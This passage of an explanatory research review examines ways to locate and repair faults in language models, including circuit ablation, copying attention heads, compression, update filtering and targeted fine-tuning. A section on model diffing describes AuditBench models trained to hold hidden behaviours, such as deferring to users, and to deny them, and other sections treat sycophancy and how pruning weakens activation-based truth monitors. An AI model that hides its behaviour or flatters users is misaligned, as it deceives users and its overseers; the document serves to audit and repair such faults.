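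The strongest evidence that the search finds something real comes from narrower tests. For each model, Liu and colleagues took five recurring mistakes and had Gemini write 100 similar problems for each. On Qwen, switching off the circuit for a mistake raised accuracy on its problems from at most 4 per cent to between 76 and 94 per cent. On Llama, accuracy rose from between 1 and 36 per cent to at least 92 per cent. These figures include the problems used to find the circuits. But for two mistakes per model, they also ran the same optimisation starting from ten random selections of rows, each the same size as the real selection. Switching off the resulting rows gave a mean accuracy of at most 13.5 per cent, against 90 to 95 per cent for the real circuits.

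Rewording the problems weakened the effect. On Qwen, switching off the original circuits raised accuracy on the reworded versions by an average of only 15 points. On problems that involve tracking changing quantities, accuracy rose from 17 to 25 per cent, compared with 91 per cent on the original wording. Llama gained 46 points on average. A new search on the reworded problems found a different circuit and brought accuracy back to about 95 per cent. Much of what the search finds, especially on Qwen, is therefore tied to particular wording.

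### Five repairs in a row

Liu and colleagues also repaired the five mistakes one after another, starting each repair from the model produced by the previous one. The table shows accuracy on each set of problems right after its own repair and again after all five.

| Repair | Qwen, at once | Qwen, at the end | Llama, at once | Llama, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 99% | 95% | 91% |
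| 2 | 100% | 99% | 87% | 79% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% | 100% | 94% |
| 4 | 94% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 76% | 76% | 100% | 100% |

No repair lost more than eight points to the ones that followed. General benchmarks changed as follows between the unrepaired model and the final one:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80 → 80 | 73 → 76 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 75 → 75 | 48 → 42 |
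| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56 → 56 | 56 → 53 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 75 → 77 | 80 → 78 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 68 → 68 | 74 → 74 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78 → 78 | 81 → 80 |
| TruthfulQA | 36 → 36 | 38 → 35 |
| MMLU mathematics | 50 → 52 | 42 → 42 |
| MMLU statistics | 72 → 69 | 55 → 54 |
| BBH multi-step arithmetic | 98 → 94 | 73 → 67 |
| Average of the last eight | 66.6 → 66.3 | 62.4 → 60.4 |

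The repairs did Qwen almost no harm, but they didn't improve its GSM8K score either. The score was 80 per cent after five successful repairs of mathematical mistakes, whereas the single repair on mixed errors had raised it to 91. Repairing a narrow set of errors apparently fixes little beyond them. Llama lost six points each on MATH-500 and multi-step arithmetic, which are close to the skill being repaired.

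The measured improvement in the medical results also depended heavily on the test. On a repair set drawn from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 3 to 78.5 per cent on Qwen and from 0 to 81 per cent on Llama. But on the public MedMCQA benchmark, Qwen went from 59 to 60 per cent and Llama stayed at 59. All the main repairs used a single random seed.

### Copying 17 attention heads

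A 2026 forum post by the researcher behind the sycophancy search above describes an experiment on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that someone had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The researcher divided the model into 1,008 units, made up of 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the MLPs. Each test ran the faulty model and the original on the same prompt, and replaced one unit's output in the faulty model with the same unit's output in the original.

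To save time, the researcher tested only the 200 units that fine-tuning had changed most. If a unit clearly improved the medical answers, the researcher also checked its effect on science questions. The researcher then combined the units that passed, adding them one at a time and keeping each one that helped without harming the science score. The final set had 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no MLP slices.

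A language model then judged answers to 36 held-out medical questions without knowing which method had produced them:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean predecessor | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Faulty model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed from the activations | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Prompt asking for safe advice | 10 | 3 | 23 |

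Copying the heads nearly restored the clean model's behaviour. On a multiple-choice version of the test, it moved the score towards the safe answers by 8.0, compared with 1.5 for copying 17 random units. But it also moved the science score by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so the effect wasn't confined to medicine. Science accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

The rank correlation between how much fine-tuning had changed a unit and how much that unit affected the behaviour was −0.167. Choosing the most heavily changed weights to repair would therefore have worked badly. The figure probably covers only the 200 units the researcher tested, which were all heavily changed, so it doesn't show how the other 808 compare.

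According to the post, the fine-tuning altered only one matrix in the MLP. If so, the 17 heads have identical weights in both models, so restoring their weights would change nothing, and copying their outputs worked because it blocked a fault that had started elsewhere. But then it's unclear how any heads got into a list of the 200 most changed units.

Copying heads also isn't yet a repair in the sense used here, because both models have to run side by side and the researcher hasn't built a version that changes the weights. The method worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where copying 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. At first it barely changed anything on Llama, until the researcher loosened the limit on changes to the science score. The experiments used one random seed and two architectures, and the researcher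 advises treating each number as a worked example.

The post also suggests that probabilities may not be a reliable guide to behaviour. Adding the "bad advice" direction to the clean model wiped out its preference for safe options on the multiple-choice test, from +25.1 to −0.2, which indicated that the researcher had installed the fault. But only two of the model's written answers to 15 questions were unsafe, compared with one after adding a random direction of the same size.

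For sycophancy, the researcher had no faulty and clean pair to compare, so the search relied on ablation, which identified 12 units. Switching them off reduced sycophancy from 97 to 78 per cent and the control score from 98 to 95. The units account for only about a fifth of the behaviour, which suggests that sycophancy is more widely spread than the bad medical advice.

### Breaking down the difference between two models

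Rank truncation can also help to discover a fault when a predecessor is available. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies SVD to the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, not to the weights themselves. It keeps only the largest part of each difference matrix:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}\approx\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$$

Adding this part back to the original model gives a new model that should show mainly the strongest effect of the fine-tuning.

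The test cases come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users or secretly favouring a country, and was trained not to confess it. Some models learned the behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, and others from chat transcripts that demonstrate it.

According to an account of the SVD method on a research forum, the researchers gave each truncated model 15 prompts that invite a confession. GPT-5 then read the answers and suggested ten possible hidden behaviours. The audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a fairly lenient rule. The reported success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for the models trained on documents, but 18 to 38 per cent for those trained on transcripts.

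The researchers suggest two reasons for the gap. A model that has read descriptions of its behaviour can describe it. Even before the training against confession, 59 per cent of the document-trained models' answers were confessions, against 10.5 per cent for the transcript-trained models. The weight differences also have different shapes. The researchers measured this with the stable rank,

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

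which is close to 1 when one part dominates. For singular values of 4 and 2, it is 1.25. The document-trained models had lower stable ranks, so truncation discarded less of the change.

The researchers hope that the largest part holds the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones hold the effects of training the model not to confess it. The results fit this idea, but they haven't confirmed it. On another model, trained to exploit 52 biases, keeping one part revealed none of the biases, while keeping two or three parts revealed three. A real fine-tuned model may well have several faults at once.

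Sheshadri and colleagues found document-trained models easier to audit with other tools too, so the gap isn't specific to SVD. Auditing may not require knowing the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding, which compares two models' token probabilities without using their weights, did as well as truncation. Both methods reveal what a fault is but don't remove it.

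### Does freezing layers show where knowledge is stored?

Sanchez used a simpler experiment to map behaviours himself in *rho-eval v2.2*. He compressed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the toolkit's default setting, froze some share of the layers, starting from the bottom, and trained the rest with LoRA for 100 steps. The table shows how much each final score differed from the original model's.

| Behaviour | 0% frozen | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | Sanchez's location |
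|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | +0.031 | +0.050 | +0.054 | +0.072 | +0.050 | Early layers |
| Toxicity | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.007 | −0.008 | Immovable |
| Bias | +0.077 | +0.093 | +0.080 | +0.023 | +0.027 | Late layers |
| Sycophancy | −0.007 | −0.007 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.027 | Early layers |
| Reasoning | +0.030 | +0.020 | +0.040 | +0.020 | 0.000 | Late layers |

The factual score improved most when only the top 7 of the 28 layers could change. Sanchez concludes that facts are concentrated in the early layers, presumably because protecting those layers helped. But the same result would appear if facts were stored in the top layers and training improved them there, or if facts were spread evenly and training fewer layers did less damage. In the same release, steering improved the factual score most at layer 24, near the top, which doesn't fit easily with facts being concentrated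 in the early layers.

The other labels are no better supported. Sycophancy and reasoning both reached their best score with half the layers frozen, yet Sanchez assigns one to early layers and the other to late layers. The sycophancy gain of 0.027 amounts to 4 of 150 probes. The clearest change is in bias, where the gain fell from 24 questions to 7 when he froze the third quarter of the network as well as the first half. Those middle-to-late layers therefore mattered for this training, but that doesn't establish that they store knowledge about bias. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the toxicity score in another experiment in the same release, so toxicity isn't immovable in general.

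A fairer test would train blocks of equal size at different depths, such as the bottom, middle and top seven layers, and repeat each run with several seeds. It would also need a model that Sanchez compressed but didn't train, because the figures combine the effects of compression and training. As it stands, the sweep is a guide to how many layers to freeze when using his toolkit on this model.

### How far the newer work answers the objection

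The newer experiments show that a small, carefully chosen set of components can control a fault, but not yet that training those components repairs it better than training others. RESCUE comes closest, but it only switched off its random selections and never trained them. The version without reinforcement learning did train a different set of rows and scored four points lower on GSM8K with both models, which is modest evidence that the choice matters. The 17 heads also outperformed random units, which supports choosing carefully, but that experiment copied activations rather than editing weights.

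A more direct test needs a model in which the right location is known beforehand. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained such models on personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group change only that group's own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Then they used existing methods to make the model forget some of the people, and compared the weights that changed with the weights that held the information.

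Each method's score is the chance that a weight inside the right set showed more sign of the edit than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the main test, on email addresses, the best existing method scored 0.515. It still suppressed the information almost as well as a method that was given the right set of weights, which scored 0.915. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit can change what a model writes without changing the place where the information is stored.

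The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models a little further on unrelated people's details. Information that the existing methods had suppressed came back more often than information suppressed by editing the right weights. For numbers such as those on driving licences, though, the best existing method held up equally well. A fault that arises in ordinary training may also not have as definite a location as the ones created here. Still, the experiment gives a reason to care about location, because a repair in the wrong place may work at first but fail after the next round of fine-tuning, and fact-editing scores don't capture that risk.

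Another difficulty is that the components that matter for a task can change during the repair. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked these components for several tasks while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The components changed substantially, even for tasks the models had already mastered, and the attention matrices shifted much more than the MLPs. Chen and colleagues argue that locating components before training them has looked successful mainly because researchers tried it on factual tasks, which rely on the more stable MLPs.

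RESCUE fits that pattern, since it searches only the MLPs. Sycophancy may not fit it, because nine of the 12 units found by ablation were attention heads. Pinpoint tuning, which trains only selected heads against sycophancy, faces the same problem. Anyone who uses such a map should repeat the search during training and also train an equal number of randomly chosen weights on the same examples. If the random choice does as well on held-out tests, the search was unnecessary, because the benefit came from changing few weights.

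## What does compressing the weights do to behaviour?

Compression can change how a model behaves even when the usual checks show no harm, and there is little evidence that it repairs anything. Sanchez argues that truncation removes noise from the attention matrices. His own figures are enough to test part of this argument, and independent research on compression addresses much of the rest.

### How CF90 works

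CF90 truncates the query, key and output matrices, then freezes the bottom 75 per cent of the layers and fine-tunes the rest at a very low learning rate for one pass through the training examples. Sanchez freezes layers to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training.

Freezing also limits how much of the truncation damage the tuning can undo. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 21 of the 28 layers stay frozen, so 63 of the 84 truncated matrices get no training after the cut. Even in the trained layers, LoRA can restore only a small part of what was removed. Truncating a square matrix with 3,584 rows to 70 per cent of its rank lowers the rank by more than 1,000, and a LoRA update with $r=8$ can raise it by at most eight. The trained layers may still learn to compensate for some of the loss.

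*rho-eval v2.2* gives these results for 20 general-knowledge probes:

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices truncated | 72 | 84 | 96 |
| Layers frozen | 18 of 24 | 21 of 28 | 24 of 32 |
| Factual rho before | 0.821 | 0.746 | 0.743 |
| Factual rho after | 0.720 | 0.725 | 0.705 |
| Retention | 95% | 100% | 95% |

Sanchez doesn't define retention, but 95 per cent of 20 probes would be 19. By this measure, the two larger models lost little and the small one lost more.

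He ran each model with three random seeds and reports a spread of 0.000. Fine-tuning normally varies with the seed and truncation doesn't, so he probably measured the models before tuning them. *Knowledge Fidelity* supports this reading, because its single command for compressing and auditing returns the same fall from 0.746 to 0.725, and its longer code example mentions tuning only in a note to the user after the audit. If so, the table shows the effect of truncation alone and doesn't test the whole method.

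### Does a 70 per cent cut save space?

At CF90's default setting, a square matrix stored as two factors takes more space than before. With 3,584 rows and columns, it needs 18.0 million numbers instead of 12.8 million. For a matrix of any shape, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, factors of rank $r$ save space only if

$$r<\frac{mn}{m+n}$$

The key matrix can be an exception. In some models several attention heads share one key, which makes this matrix much narrower. A key matrix with 512 rows and 3,584 columns holds 1.84 million numbers, while factors at 70 per cent of its rank hold 1.47 million. But the query and output matrices add far more than this saves, so a layer with two square matrices of the size above and one narrow key matrix would still need 36 per cent more space for the three.

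Methods that aim for a smaller model count differently. *SigmaScale* (2026) starts from the share $c$ of the numbers to keep and sets the rank to

$$k=\frac{c\,mn}{m+n}$$

To keep 70 per cent of the numbers in the 3,584-row matrix, the rank has to drop to 1,254, which is 35 per cent of the full rank and half the rank CF90 leaves.

The documentation doesn't specify whether the toolkit stores two factors or multiplies them back into one matrix of the original size. It probably multiplies them back, because its deployment scripts pass the result to ordinary programs for running models, such as vLLM and llama.cpp. The file would then hold as many weights as before. Either way, CF90 filters these models without making them smaller. The reduction in size comes later, when the export script rounds the weights to about four bits each.

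### Is the discarded part noise?

Sanchez's evidence for noise removal is a set of six probes about popular false memories. He truncated the models to different ranks and measured rho on these six and on two other sets:

| Model | Rank kept | 20 general facts | 6 false memories | 5 medical myths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% | 0.746 | 0.829 | −0.700 |
| | 90% | 0.713 | 0.943 | −0.900 |
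| | 70% | 0.725 | 0.943 | −0.600 |
| | 50% | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.600 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 0.821 | 0.257 | 0.100 |
| | 90% | 0.821 | 0.371 | 0.100 |
| | 80% | 0.690 | 0.257 | 0.600 |
| | 70% | 0.720 | 0.771 | 0.100 |
| | 60% | 0.714 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| | 50% | 0.761 | 0.714 | 0.700 |

With six items, Spearman's formula becomes

$$\rho=1-\frac{\sum d_i^2}{35}$$

so the rise from 0.829 to 0.943 on the larger model means that the sum of squared rank differences fell from 6 to 2. A sum of 2 means that two neighbouring probes have swapped places, and three separate swaps of this kind make a sum of 6. The improvement is therefore about two fewer swaps among six probes. On Mistral-7B, rho rose from 0.771 to 0.829, and the sum fell from 8 to 6. Because the sum is always even, that is the smallest change possible.

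The small Qwen model improved much more, with the sum falling from 26 to 8, but its score on the 20 general facts fell at the same settings. Truncation never raised the general-facts score on any of the three models, at any rank Sanchez tried. If truncation stripped noise from factual knowledge in general, scores on the general facts, the largest probe set, should have improved too.

The medical scores are too erratic to support any conclusion. On the larger model, rho is −0.900 at 90 per cent of the rank and 0.600 at 50 per cent. Sanchez warns that ordinary truncation loses facts below 70 per cent, yet these scores would mean that the model handles medicine best at 50 per cent. With only five items, a few changes in their order can move rho from one end of the scale towards the other.

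The way Sanchez chose the rank is also a problem. The toolkit's denoising option tries ranks from 50 to 90 per cent and reports the one with the highest rho, measured by default on the six false-memory probes. For the small Qwen model, it reports a gain of 0.514 at 60 per cent. Taking the best of five results on six probes will tend to produce a gain even if truncation only shuffles the order of the probes. A fair test would choose the rank on one set of probes and report the score on another. It would also report how many true statements the model prefers, which rho doesn't measure. Sanchez reports that the small model preferred three out of six before truncation but gives no count after it.

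Below 70 per cent, Sanchez advises using gradients on factual probes to decide which parts to keep, and he reports that this retains three times as much at half rank. The gradients wouldn't help if size alone separated knowledge from noise, so this result counts against the idea that small parts are noise. *Beyond Variance* (2026) makes a similar point about a model's activations, where factual knowledge often lies in directions that vary little but strongly affect the output. A method that keeps the directions of greatest variance will tend to discard that knowledge. This means that a small component may matter, though it doesn't refute Sanchez directly, because activations aren't weights.

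### LASER and cuts to selected matrices

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) is a better-known source for the idea that truncation can improve a model. It reported that removing the smaller parts of selected weight matrices often improves a trained language model's performance, sometimes by a lot. The method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), adds no weights and needs no further training.

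LASER's gains came from truncating MLP matrices, so Sanchez's advice never to truncate them is too strong as a general rule. Sanchez says that doing so "destroys model at any compression level", which may still be compatible with LASER's results. LASER truncates particular matrices in particular layers, whereas CF90 truncates the same kinds of matrix throughout the model. A model could still work after one MLP matrix is heavily truncated, but not after all of them are lightly truncated.

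LASER also doesn't justify CF90's flat cut, because LASER's benefit depends on cutting in the right place. Anyone who chooses that place by comparing test scores needs separate questions to confirm the gain, as with the denoising option.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, took up LASER's idea and applied it to LoRA additions. They leave the original weights alone, split a trained addition into its parts with SVD, and estimate how strongly each part affects the error measure. If $G$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the addition, the estimate for part $k$ is

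$$g_k=u_k^{\top}Gv_k$$

They then raise or lower the singular values and keep the directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ fixed. On Llama-3.1-8B this changes only 1,024 numbers, 16 in each of two matrices per layer, across 32 layers. The best gains were 4.4 points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and 2.4 points on HumanEval, a programming test.

As a control, Tian and colleagues raised and lowered the same number of singular values at random, and this sometimes beat the unedited addition too. So a better score after editing singular values doesn't prove that the editor found noise. Sanchez's tables include no random control to show whether random edits would also have improved the score.

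### Filtering the update

A repairer who has the original model can filter just the changes that fine-tuning made. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) does this with DG-Hard, a method designed to recover abilities that fine-tuning has damaged. In one of the paper's examples, training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions raised its medical score but sharply lowered its mathematics score.

DG-Hard is based on the assumption that a fine-tuning update consists of a few strong directions, which carry the new task, plus random noise from many small training steps. If the entries of a large $n$ by $n$ matrix are independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, its singular values stay below about $2\sigma\sqrt n$, so a singular value clearly above that level is unlikely to be noise. DG-Hard uses a slightly higher cut-off, $2.309\,\sigma\sqrt n$, which Gavish and Donoho derived as the best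 choice for recovering the signal.

For each weight matrix, the procedure is:

1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the update.
2. Split the update into its parts with SVD.
3. Estimate the noise from the median singular value. For a square matrix, the cut-off works out at 2.858 times the median.
4. Keep the parts above the cut-off, drop the rest, and add the result to the original weights.

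For example, if the median singular value is 0.01, only parts with singular values above 0.0286 remain. The number of parts kept therefore depends on the update, whereas CF90 always keeps 70 per cent. DG-Hard needs no data or training.

Going back to the original model would cure all the damage, but it would also undo the fine-tuning. To avoid rewarding this, Abro and Tahir score four things separately. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven tasks each, making 14 settings, and tested every result on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 had fallen by at least three points, 55 had risen by at least three, and 41 had stayed about the same. With $s_B$, $s_F$ and $s_M$ for the scores of the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, the first two measures are averages of

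$$\text{healed}=\frac{s_M-s_F}{s_B-s_F}\qquad\text{preserved}=\frac{s_M-s_B}{s_F-s_B}$$

over the scores that fell and the scores that rose, respectively. If a score fell from 80 to 60 and the repair brought it to 75, the damage is 75 per cent healed. The third measure is the share of unchanged scores that stay less than three points below the original. The fourth is how much of the fine-tuned model's score on its own task survives. A harmonic mean combines them, so a method that fails on one gets a low total.

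| Method | Healed | Preserved | No new damage | Own task | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 73.1 | 85.4 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| WiSE-FT (averages the two models' weights) | 76.3 | 55.8 | 90.2 | 97.5 | 76.4 |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 85.8 | 4.7 | 85.4 | 94.9 | 16.3 |
| V-SoftMask (slows changes to important units) | 14.3 | 94.7 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 39.7 |
| FAPM (prunes the update weight by weight) | 86.9 | −6.2 | 97.6 | 77.8 | 0.0 |

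DG-Hard beats simple averaging almost entirely because it preserves more improvements. Their healing results are within each other's margins of error, and averaging newly damaged two fewer of the 41 scores. DG-Hard did best on the Qwen model, which reasons at length before answering, and only matched the strongest alternative on Llama.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. Abro and Tahir report that DG-Hard restored safety on three measures, although the method uses no safety data. This is plausible because the original weights contain the safety training and the filter moves the model back towards them.

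DG-Hard can't remove a fault that the original model already had. It may also keep a fault that the model learned strongly during fine-tuning, because it retains the largest parts of the update. Researchers keep those same parts when they use the difference between two models to expose a hidden behaviour. DG-Hard also does nothing to an ordinary LoRA addition. With rank 16 in a matrix of thousands of rows, most singular values are zero, so the median and the cut-off are zero too, apart from rounding error, and all 16 components of the update survive. A firm that has damaged its own model through full fine-tuning could reasonably try DG-Hard, but it can't replace the compression step when someone repairs a downloaded model.

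### Damage that the usual checks miss

Most people check a compressed model with multiple-choice tests and perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text and equals $e^{-c(x)}$, where $c(x)$ is the mean log-probability from the audit, so lower is better. The two checks can give conflicting results. *LowRankArena* (2026) compared SVD truncation on Llama-3.1-8B with pruning, which removes weights or whole units. Truncation did about as well as pruning on multiple-choice tests, but under heavy compression, several truncation methods raised perplexity far more than pruning did.

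A compressed model can have good perplexity and still fail in ways that perplexity doesn't reveal. The most relevant evidence comes from Kennedy and Kennedy's *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026), because they tested truncation. They gave models a procedure with ten steps, plus an eleventh that applied only under a certain condition, and added a second procedure to the prompt as a distraction. They asked each model to list the steps of the first procedure, then counted any extra steps that didn't belong to it. The table shows how many more of these extra steps appeared per answer than with the uncompressed model, with 95 per cent intervals. A perplexity ratio of 1.069 means that perplexity rose by 6.9 per cent.

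| Model | Compression | Perplexity ratio | Extra wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Truncated | 1.069 | 1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
| | Truncated further | 1.201 | 2.93 (2.15 to 3.75) |
| | Pruned | 1.176 | −0.15 (−0.38 to 0.04) |
| Qwen3-8B | Truncated | 1.17 | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
| | Pruned | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truncated | 1.089 | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.17) |
| | Truncated further | 1.290 | 1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
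| | Pruned | 1.289 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |

At similar perplexity, truncation led to more wrong steps than pruning on all three models. The claim that compressed models pass the usual checks and then fail is less well supported. Kennedy and Kennedy set the acceptable perplexity ratio at 1.15 but count Qwen as passing at 1.17. Llama failed only at 1.290, where the perplexity check would have caught it, so Mistral is the one clear case. Some of the wrong steps may have come from the distracting procedure, so "invented" can mean that the model mixed up two texts.

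They suggest that the shape of the error matters, as well as its size. Truncation removes whole directions, whereas pruning scatters small errors across the matrix. They propose screening models with two measurements of the change $\Delta W$ that need no test data. The first is the share of the squared error in its eight largest parts, and the second is the total squared error relative to the squared weights. A model fails if the first exceeds 0.007 and the second exceeds 0.01. This rule classified six compressed models correctly, but those were the models they had used to set the limits.

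Kennedy and Kennedy used a sensitivity measure to choose how far to truncate each matrix, while CF90 truncates only the attention matrices, all by the same amount, so their figures don't transfer directly. They still show that a re-audit could miss a model adding steps to a procedure if it only tests whether the model ranks Canberra above Sydney as Australia's capital.

Text generation can fail in a different way after pruning. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, gave Llama models the first 50 tokens of a text and let them write on. They counted how often the result got stuck repeating the same phrase:

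| Model | Random sampling | Always the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Parts of each layer removed | 12.4% | 63.1% |
| Whole layers removed | 15.4% | 63.7% |

They had already fine-tuned the pruned models on a standard set of instructions and answers, and the loops remained. Their explanation separates the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. At each step the software picks from a shortlist of likely tokens. If the tokens that continue the loop have total probability $a$ and the other tokens on the shortlist have $e$, the chance of staying is

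$$\frac{a}{a+e}$$

A loop continues only if the model stays in it at every step, so a small change in the chance of staying has a large effect on how many loops last. If that chance is 95 per cent, about 8 per cent of loops last 50 steps, compared with about 60 per cent if it is 99 per cent. Under random sampling, changing two tokens at the start of each loop cut the unpruned model's repetition rate from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent.

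Teacher-forced probes can't detect this failure, because the model never continues from its own output and so can't loop. Detecting it requires having the compressed model generate text, and counting repetitions in that text isn't enough. *ShortOPD* (2026) found that repetition rose as more layers were removed from a model, until about 12 were gone, and then fell because the text had become too incoherent to be repetitive.

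Lee and colleagues reduced the loops by training pruned models to prefer a normal continuation to a looping one at the point where the loop begins, and to stay close to the unpruned model's confident predictions. On Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered repetition to 0.57 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent for ordinary training on the unpruned model's predictions, though perplexity was slightly worse (23.12 instead of 21.69). But this training repairs damage that compression caused, and it takes effort that a repairer could have put into fixing the original fault.

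Pruning also makes it harder to tell from a model's activations whether a statement it is processing is true. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, set half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish true statements from false ones using activations from one layer, and tested them on a topic left out of training. The table shows average accuracy for four kinds of classifier.

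| Classifier | Unpruned | Pruned evenly | Pruned with their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 82.2% | 55.2% | 60.2% |
| Difference of means | 90.2% | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Truth and polarity direction | 93.2% | 85.6% | 87.9% |

The loss ranges from about 8 to 27 points depending on the classifier, so some of the information is still there but harder to extract. These tests measure activations and don't show that the pruned model writes more falsehoods. They matter to anyone using activations for diagnosis or monitoring, because a detector built on the original model may stop working after pruning.

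Fu and colleagues first tried pruning less in the layers where true and false statements were easiest to separate. This did slightly worse than pruning every layer equally. Their final method keeps this approach for the later layers, but prunes each of the first ten according to how many unusually important weights it contains. As in the fact-editing experiments, the place where information was easiest to read was a poor guide to which weights to change.

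### Rounding the weights, and the order of the steps

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. Many firms quantise a model just before deploying it, which can undo an earlier repair. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart. If a repair moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4 and the change is lost. A move from 0.44 to 0.46 becomes a jump from 0.4 to 0.5, five times as large as intended.

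In unlearning, developers train a model to forget certain information, but quantising the model afterwards is known to be able to bring that information back. Unlearning methods try to change the weights as little as possible to protect everything else the model has learned, and rounding erases small changes. Behavioural repair also aims to keep changes small, so it runs the same risk, though the size of the effect on sycophancy or bias would need its own test.

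Truncating a matrix after a repair can do similar harm. If the repair added a weak direction, truncation may discard it.

It is therefore safer to compress first and repair afterwards, as rho-surgery does with truncation. But the toolkit's export script quantises the model to about four bits after the final audit, so users may run a version that nobody has tested. Sanchez's earlier work gives some reason for concern. When he combined CF90 with rounding to eight bits, retention was 72 to 77 per cent on Qwen-0.5B and Llama-7B. With CF90 alone, it was 95 per cent on the Qwen model, though he may have used different probes for the two tests.

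A developer can avoid rounding the repair by quantising the base model first, training a LoRA repair on it, and keeping the repair in a separate file at higher precision. A developer who instead merges the repair into the weights and then quantises them has to rerun the audit on the exported file. A firm that doesn't need a smaller model can skip compression, since truncating to 70 per cent saves no space and Sanchez's evidence that it removes noise is weak.

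## How is fine-tuning aimed at one fault while the rest is kept?

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the repair examples more probable but does nothing to preserve the model's other behaviour, which may change too. To aim the training at one fault, a repairer can select the examples, add terms to the loss, or limit which weights may change.

A simpler safeguard is to lower the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that this greatly reduces the damage to general abilities, while performance in the target domain stays about the same. Those tests covered specialist domains, not behavioural faults. But lowering the rate takes no extra work, so a more elaborate method is worth using only if it works better.

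### Choosing the examples

Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, tested whether half of the repair data can do the work of all of it. They repaired toxicity in four open models with 0.8 to 2.8 billion weights: GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo and Pythia. The repair set pairs toxic continuations of a prompt with harmless ones. They chose half of the data in several ways:

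- at random
- with K-Center, which keeps adding the example least like those already chosen
- with GraNd, which keeps the examples with the largest gradients
- with CCS, which draws examples from every level of difficulty
- with SAPS, their own method, which groups examples by meaning and keeps those farthest from the centre of each group.

They combined each choice with five training methods. DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining) trains all the weights on the harmless continuations. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to prefer the harmless continuation to the toxic one. IRepair trains one layer at a time. The other two methods are versions of DAPT and IRepair that add a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text. An automatic detector then gave each repaired model's responses to 50 provocative prompts toxicity scores from 0 to 100.

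Li and Wang conclude that SAPS gives the best balance of repair, preserved ability and cost. On toxicity alone, its lead over random choice is slight. SAPS had the lower average in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and training method, and if the two were equally likely to win each one, SAPS would win at least 13 about 13 per cent of the time. On Pythia, the largest model, random choice did better in four of the five combinations. Training on all the pairs beat SAPS in 13 of the 20 combinations.

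The margins are also wide, as these results for DAPT on GPT-2 XL show:

| Examples used | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| None (unrepaired) | 44.8 |
| All pairs | 12.8 ± 6.8 |
| Half, K-Center | 10.8 ± 8.7 |
| Half, SAPS | 11.3 ± 9.6 |
| Half, GraNd | 18.6 ± 7.6 |
| Half, random | 26.9 ± 5.5 |
| Half, CCS | 27.7 ± 14.6 |

Some of the more striking figures come from the way Li and Wang summarise the results. They divide the drop in toxicity from partial data by the drop from the full data:

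$$\frac{t_{\text{unrepaired}}-t_{\text{part}}}{t_{\text{unrepaired}}-t_{\text{all}}}$$

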